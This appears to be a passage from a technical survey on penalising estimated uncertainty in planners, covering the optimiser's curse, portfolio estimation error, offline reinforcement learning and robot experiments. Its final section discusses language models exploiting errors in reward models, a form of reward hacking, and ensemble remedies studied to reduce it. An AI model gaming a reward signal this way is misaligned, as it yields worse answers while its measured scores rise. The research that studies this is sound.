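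Suppose the strong measurement provides 10 units of information. At the first location, the variance is 1/11 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.82. At the second it is always 0.5, so a planner that minimised the true average would choose the second location even without risk aversion. But the approximation divides 1 by the *average* information, which gives 0.33 for the first location and makes it look better. This reversal occurs whenever the strong measurement provides more than 1.25 units. In these cases, the variance penalty mainly corrects an error in the mean.

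Power utility also fails beyond the limit. With η = 4, utility falls towards minus infinity as W approaches zero, but it is positive when W is negative, as it was in those 147 runs. The planner avoids this problem only because its approximation uses the mean and variance of W instead of the utility of each outcome. A designer who expects some runs to exceed the limit would need a different utility function.

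Chaves and colleagues also assume that measurements succeed or fail independently. On path A at the second decision, the robot could attempt 35 matches, and independent failures would partly average out. But murky water could make most of the matches fail together, and the true variance would then be much higher than the planner predicts.

*Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) describes a later robot planner that combines two measures of risk. It finds paths for several vehicles with A*, a standard search algorithm, using a cost based on the mean and variance of each path. It then uses CVaR to assign the paths to vehicles. Because A* adds up costs one segment at a time, this planner also leaves out covariances, so a mistake that affects a whole region of the map would make a path through it look safer than it is.

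## Whether penalising estimated uncertainty makes planners safer

Wall Street Tree Search was steadier than ordinary beam search, but its tests did not show how much of this came from penalising variance. The penalty makes a planner safer only if its uncertainty estimates are highest for the plans most likely to fail.

### The optimiser's curse

The best argument for penalising estimated uncertainty comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

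Suppose ten plans are equally good, and a planner estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average. This average overestimate is 0.85 for three plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so it grows as the planner compares more plans.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the chosen plan's overestimate averages zero or more. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

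Disappointment does not always mean a bad choice, because a planner choosing among ten equally good plans loses nothing whichever it picks. The table shows results for three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of 1. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation.

| Δ | Average overestimate of the chosen plan | Chance of choosing the best plan |
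|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Smith and Winkler's original paper gave the overestimate at Δ = 1 as only 0.22, so the optimizer's curse shrinks more slowly with increasing Δ than they first thought.

### When a penalty corrects the error

If the planner's errors are equally large for every plan, a penalty on uncertainty subtracts the same amount from every score and the ranking stays the same. So a penalty could not help the delivery robot tell good shortcuts from bad ones when each shortcut had three recorded trips.

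A penalty can improve the ranking when the errors differ in size and the planner knows roughly how large they are. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. Suppose the true values of plans vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the planner's estimate v of one plan has an error variance of s². If both distributions are normal, the expected value of the plan, given its estimate, is

m + [τ²/(τ² + s²)](v − m).

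The correction pulls every estimate towards the mean, and the least reliable ones furthest. The next table shows the correction with m = 0 and τ = 1 alongside a simple penalty of (λ/2)s² with λ = 2.

| Plan | Estimate | Standard error | Bayesian value | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A planner that trusts its estimates picks A, while a planner using either correction picks B. The penalty leads to B only because the chosen λ lies between about 1.33 and 4. With a smaller λ the planner still picks A, and with a larger one it picks C. To match the Bayesian correction exactly, λ would have to equal 2(v − m)/(τ² + s²), which is different for each plan. The Bayesian correction also raises the estimate for a plan that looks worse than average, whereas a penalty always lowers it.

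If the planner has already made the Bayesian correction, a further penalty counts the same uncertainty twice. The variances left after the correction are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Subtracting λ/2 times these variances makes C the best plan for any λ above 2, and choosing C lowers expected value by 0.2. The penalty no longer corrects an error, though a risk-averse designer might accept the loss.

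Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get the probabilities that the Bayesian correction needs. The planner can estimate them from the whole set of plans, using *hierarchical* Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's commentary, says that Smith and Winkler's paper and the statistician's own earlier paper on the same problem both use this method. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 2 and each has an error variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. If the estimates vary no more than their errors would explain, the plans are probably about equally good.

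Ben-Haim's alternative avoids probabilities. The planner sets a minimum acceptable value c and picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error before its value falls below c. Each plan's score is (v − c)/s, where v is its estimated value and s is the scale of its error. With c = 0.5, plan B scores 2 and plan A scores 1.5, but with c = 1.2, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, so the higher minimum favours the less certain plan. The method still requires the relative sizes of the plans' possible errors.

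### Estimation error in finance

Investors ran into the same problem decades earlier. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that mean-variance optimisation tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, it can do worse than putting equal amounts in every asset. Michaud still considered it better than many improvised methods, because it uses information efficiently and can account for a client's constraints.

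*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models on seven sets of market data. The models were the basic mean-variance method and extensions designed to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than weighting all assets equally. One of the performance measures was the certainty equivalent, which is close to the mean-variance score.

Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the mean-variance method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

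The main reason is that average returns are hard to measure. If an asset's annual return has a standard deviation of 20%, the average of five years of returns has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 250 years of returns, the standard error is still about 1.3 points. The number of means, variances and covariances an investor needs also grows quickly, from 350 for 25 assets to 1,325 for 50.

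Markowitz's penalty does little to stop the optimiser from exploiting errors in the estimated returns, because the penalty applies to the variance of returns, most of which comes from chance. The variance is also an estimate, so the optimiser can exploit errors in it too. According to *Error Maximization*, the optimiser puts too much into assets whose estimated standard deviations and correlations are too low.

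A planner that measures uncertainty with a small ensemble can make the same mistake. Suppose ten plans have the same average prediction and the same true variance, and the planner estimates each variance from an ensemble of three models. If the predictions are independent and normally distributed, each estimate follows an exponential distribution, and the lowest of the ten averages one tenth of the true variance. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, which wrongly appears far safer than the others.

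Some investors think Michaud's criticism is exaggerated. Mark Kritzman called the phrase "error maximization" hype in 2006, and Michaud (2019), by then head of an investment firm, published a reply. Large errors in the portfolio may also barely lower the investor's score. In the earlier two-asset example with a correlation of 0.9, overestimating asset A's return by one percentage point more than doubles its share, but lowers the score by only about 0.09 percentage points a year because the two assets behave so similarly.

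That defence works only for small errors, because the loss grows with the square of the error. If the investor overestimated A's return by five points, which is less than the standard error after five years, the loss would be about 2.2 points.

Later work has tried to reduce estimation error. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* lists a series of such attempts, and treats the amount of data that DeMiguel and colleagues called for as a serious problem for investment theory. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao (2021) found evidence that shrinking the estimated covariances towards a simpler pattern improves performance. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) points out that strategies based only on variances and covariances avoid estimating average returns. A planner usually cannot do the same, because the plan with the least variance may be to do nothing.

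### MOPO and penalties in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning took up uncertainty penalties because its planners cannot check their models in the environment. In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, which became a standard reference point. It replaces each predicted reward r with

r − cu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and c is a fixed weight. If the penalties along a trajectory are always large enough to cover the effect of the model's errors, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return. A planner that maximises this bound cannot be badly surprised.

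The guarantee holds only if u is an upper bound on the model's error, which a planner cannot compute from its data alone. MOPO instead used the largest standard deviation that any model in its ensemble predicted. This often worked on the benchmarks of the time, but the models can all predict a small standard deviation where their error is large, and then u no longer bounds the error.

Later results suggest the penalty is not essential. Ni and colleagues' NEUBAY, which has no explicit penalty for uncertainty, scored far higher than Wall Street Tree Search and nearly as high as the best method in their comparison.

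### A robot that collided more often

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether this kind of penalty prevents accidents. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre by 10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It sensed its surroundings with 32 laser beams, and a collision ended the run. At each step, the planner generated 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest score, which combined the predicted final distance to the goal, a small penalty for effort and a weighted risk term.

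Wang kept the model and planner the same and changed only the risk term. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

| Weight on risk | Model disagreement | Collision predictor | Distance to nearest obstacle | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

The collision predictor is a small neural network trained on about 50,000 recorded states and actions, each labelled by whether a collision followed. Disagreement between models measures how unsure the planner is about where the robot will be. Wang explains that this uncertainty has little to do with danger. Across some 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative, because an obstacle the robot has already seen is fairly predictable.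 The models disagreed most in open areas with little data, so penalising disagreement pushed the robot out of those areas and into narrow gaps.

The results are stronger evidence that the penalty did not help than that it did harm. If the runs are treated as independent, the rise in the collision rate from 26% to 34% is about 1.75 standard errors, which could be chance. On the same assumption, the penalty is unlikely to have reduced collisions by more than about one percentage point. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles in every condition, which allows a more sensitive test, but reports that test only for the comparison between disagreement and the collision predictor, which showed a clear difference.

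The experiment is also an unusually hard test of the penalty, because the planner's cost function left out collisions. With no risk term, the planner headed for the goal, so the disagreement penalty had to make up for the missing collision term. A mean-variance planner would include the loss from a collision in W and penalise disagreement about the *return*. Suppose the models place the robot within 5 centimetres of each other, but a wall runs through the middle of that range. Some models predict a collision and others do not, so the variance of the return is large despite the small disagreement about position. In an open field, the models could disagree about position by half a metre without affecting the return much.

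The alternatives also had an advantage, because the planner calculated the distance to the nearest obstacle from a map of the obstacles' current positions and did not have to predict them.

Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot cannot see everything that matters and a small change in action can cause a sudden large loss. Wang expects penalties on model uncertainty to work better when the planner can see the full state and costs change smoothly. Wang recommends testing any risk signal against recorded failures before using it, and rejecting signals whose correlation with failure is below 0.3, a test that disagreement would have failed.

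### Mistaking noise for ignorance

A disagreement penalty can also fail because the world is noisy. In *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) studied a system that decides how long each bus should wait at a stop. Buses tend to bunch because a late bus meets more passengers, which delays it further. Traffic and demand in their simulation were random, so good decisions often had bad results.

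Their system used an ensemble of ten critics, networks that estimate the value of each action. It penalised disagreement between critics, which was meant to measure missing data, and included a separate term based on the size of the networks' weights, which was meant to handle noise. The table shows average rewards late in training over three runs, with values closer to zero being better.

| System | Reward (thousands) |
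|---|---|
| Full system | −435 ± 16 |
| Two critics and no uncertainty terms | −504 ± 30 |
| Weight-size term only | −519 ± 19 |
| Disagreement penalties only | −926 ± 170 |

The system with only the disagreement penalties did far worse than the one with no uncertainty terms. In a separate check on one simulated day, never holding a bus scored −841. A simple rule that evens out the gaps between buses scored −437, about as good as the full system.

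The first version of the paper concluded that separating the two kinds of uncertainty had prevented a collapse, because an ensemble alone treats noise as missing data. A later version, with a new title, withdraws this conclusion. In all three runs of a controlled comparison, the full system did worse with the weight-size term than without it. In the bus experiments, the term had also been adding to the value estimates instead of penalising them.

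The later version supports a narrower finding. Critics that learned from the lowest of the ten estimates undervalued good actions, and learning from the average improved the results. Zhang and Zheng say their experiments do not show which kind of uncertainty the disagreement measured. The law of total variance separates chance from model uncertainty only if the planner's models represent what the planner does not know, and critics can disagree for other reasons, such as random differences in training. Noisy results also do not always cause disagreement, since identical critics trained on the same noisy results would agree.

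The later version also tested eight methods on simulated robots while repeatedly changing the strength of gravity. Two of the most pessimistic methods did worst. One learns from the lowest estimate among ten critics, and the other discards the highest predicted returns. Zhang and Zheng warn that the scores alone do not prove pessimism caused the poor results.

### Penalising the spread of recorded returns

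The strongest recent results in favour of caution come from penalising the spread of returns instead of disagreement between models. In *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments*, Kang and Kwon (2026) train a network to propose actions like those in a dataset and a critic to predict the distribution of returns for each proposed action. The system then takes the action with the best score.

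Their datasets mix behaviour of very different quality, so the same action can lead to success in one recording and failure in another. Kang and Kwon argue that actions with consistent results are more dependable. Their *variance-averse expectation* gives each possible return z a weight proportional to

p(z)[1 − C(z)]^δ,

where p(z) is its probability, C(z) is the probability of a return no higher than z, and δ sets the degree of caution. Low returns therefore count for more.

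Despite its name, this is a measure of downside risk. When there are many possible returns, each with a small probability, it is close to the average of the lowest of δ + 1 independent draws. The usual setting of δ = 2 gives the average of the lowest of three draws, which is the measure Ruszczyński and Zhang's method uses with N = 3. In this ideal form, it never penalises a higher return.

Kang and Kwon compared scoring rules, keeping the rest of the system the same. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, on one task from each of three simulated mazes. Entropic risk is a risk measure related to exponential utility. The Sharpe ratio is the mean return divided by its standard deviation, and the Sortino ratio divides by downside deviation instead.

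| Scoring rule | Walking humanoid | Maze with random teleporters | Maze with exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 77 | 38 | 84 |
| Mean-variance | 80 | 46 | 85 |
| Entropic risk | 79 | 44 | 86 |
| CVaR | 83 | 54 | 2 |
| Sharpe ratio | – | 25 | 64 |
| Sortino ratio | – | 30 | 70 |
| Variance-averse expectation | 87 | 71 | 93 |

The mean-variance rule beat expected return on all three tasks, but only slightly. Its largest gain, eight points in the teleporter maze, is about 1.7 standard errors. Kang and Kwon's own rule, the variance-averse expectation, scored 25 points above mean-variance in that maze. They tuned the mean-variance, entropic and CVaR rules separately for each task. They mostly kept their own rule at δ = 2, but used δ = 7 for the teleporter maze, where its lead was largest.

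These gains probably come from correcting errors in the planner's estimates. These tasks reward reaching the goal, and a success rate is an average, so a planner that maximised expected return using accurate estimates should succeed about as often as any other. If a more cautious rule succeeds more often, the estimates were probably too high for some unreliable actions, which is consistent with the optimiser's curse. Caution may also have made training more stable, because the same rule chose the actions that the critic learned from.

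Too much caution made planners perform very badly. CVaR succeeded only 2% of the time with exploratory data, even at the best setting Kang and Kwon found. The performance of their own rule also fell sharply on the same task when δ was 5 or more. In such data, most recordings may end in failure whatever the first action was, so the worst outcomes are little help in judging which action is better.

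Kang and Kwon also tested their full system on six of the robot locomotion datasets used for Wall Street Tree Search. Their system averaged 80.0, compared with 79.4 for the best of four other methods. They suggest that variance adds little to the expected return when all the data come from a single policy.

### One risk measure for both kinds of uncertainty

If chance and model uncertainty are hard to separate, a planner could treat them alike by using CVaR. In 2021, Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes proposed a planner that maximises the CVaR of its total return while it learns which model is true.

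A 2023 method called 1R2R extended the idea to offline learning. Earlier methods combined a risk measure, to handle chance, with a separate technique for keeping the policy close to the data. 1R2R instead draws possible next states from an ensemble of models and gives more weight to those with low values. Random outcomes and disagreement between models each spread out the possible next states, so a single risk measure discourages both. The method performed well on deterministic benchmarks and beat existing methods on risk-averse objectives in random environments.

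The designer then has one setting to choose instead of two, but the planner cannot penalise model uncertainty more heavily than chance, even though a mistake in the model repeats on every run while the effects of chance average out over many runs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, also combine the two, but use the result to decide how strictly to enforce a safety constraint, which can override the chosen action. Their system drives a simulated car through junctions without traffic lights. An ensemble of critics predicts the distribution of returns. The system measures how much the critics disagree about the worst part of that distribution and how widely returns vary within that part, then adds the two variances together.

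Li and colleagues report that the system outperformed other safe-learning methods, including in unfamiliar situations. Its design partly avoids the problem in Wang's experiment because the constraint defines what counts as dangerous, such as being too close to another car, and uncertainty only changes the safety margin.

### When every model makes the same mistake

All of these ensemble methods can fail when the models agree with each other but are wrong. A common way to build an ensemble is to train each model on a random resample of the data. Every resample of the delivery robot's three trips contains three open gates, so every maximum-likelihood model predicts that the gate is always open. Because the models don't disagree, a penalty on disagreement won't change the robot's choice, however large the penalty is.

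More generally, suppose each model's estimate of a plan's value has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of K models then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K,

while the expected variance between models is 1 − ρ. The next table shows what happens when a planner uses the average of five models to choose among ten equally good plans, with errors that are independent from plan to plan.

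| Correlation between models' errors | Variance between models | Error variance of their average | Overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.54 |

As the models' errors become more alike, the ensemble looks more certain while its predictions get worse. Adding models does not solve the problem. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would leave an overestimate of 1.09.

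An error that affects every *plan* equally is much less harmful. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop an oil field that all depend on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every option looks too good, but the ranking may still be right. Wang argues that hidden conditions, such as an obstacle the robot cannot see, often shift all predictions similarly, and that this is why models of very different accuracy led to similar planning in several of the tests.

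A model can pass a *calibration* check and still have some of these problems. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, its 95% ranges should contain the truth 95% of the time. Wang's models passed a standard calibration test, but their disagreement predicted collisions poorly.

Calibration can also fail for the plan the planner selects, even if it holds for each plan separately. Suppose the planner gives a correct 95% range for each of ten equally good plans. The true value of any one plan falls below its range 2.5% of the time. But for the plan with the highest estimate, this happens 22% of the time, because one overestimate that large among the ten is enough to cause it.

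### Reward models for language models

Developers can use the same penalty when training language models. They often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. With enough optimisation, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is model exploitation applied to a model of human judgement. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, so the optimiser's curse applies to it directly.

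In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models as a remedy. One rule scored each answer by the average predicted reward minus a multiple of the variance between models, and another used the lowest of the five predictions. The researchers used a larger reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the "true" quality of every answer.

Both rules nearly eliminated the decline in quality under best-of-n sampling, and improved results by as much as 70%. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the decline, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. The benefits remained when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

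The test favoured ensembles in one respect, because the wrong labels were random and so affected each model somewhat differently. If human judges consistently prefer longer or more confident answers, every reward model trained on their choices will learn that preference, and the variance between models will not reveal it.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found this weakness in another 2023 study. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they worked best when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) instead of differing only in the final stage. But even with these ensembles, the language model still exploited some errors, because all the reward models made similar ones.
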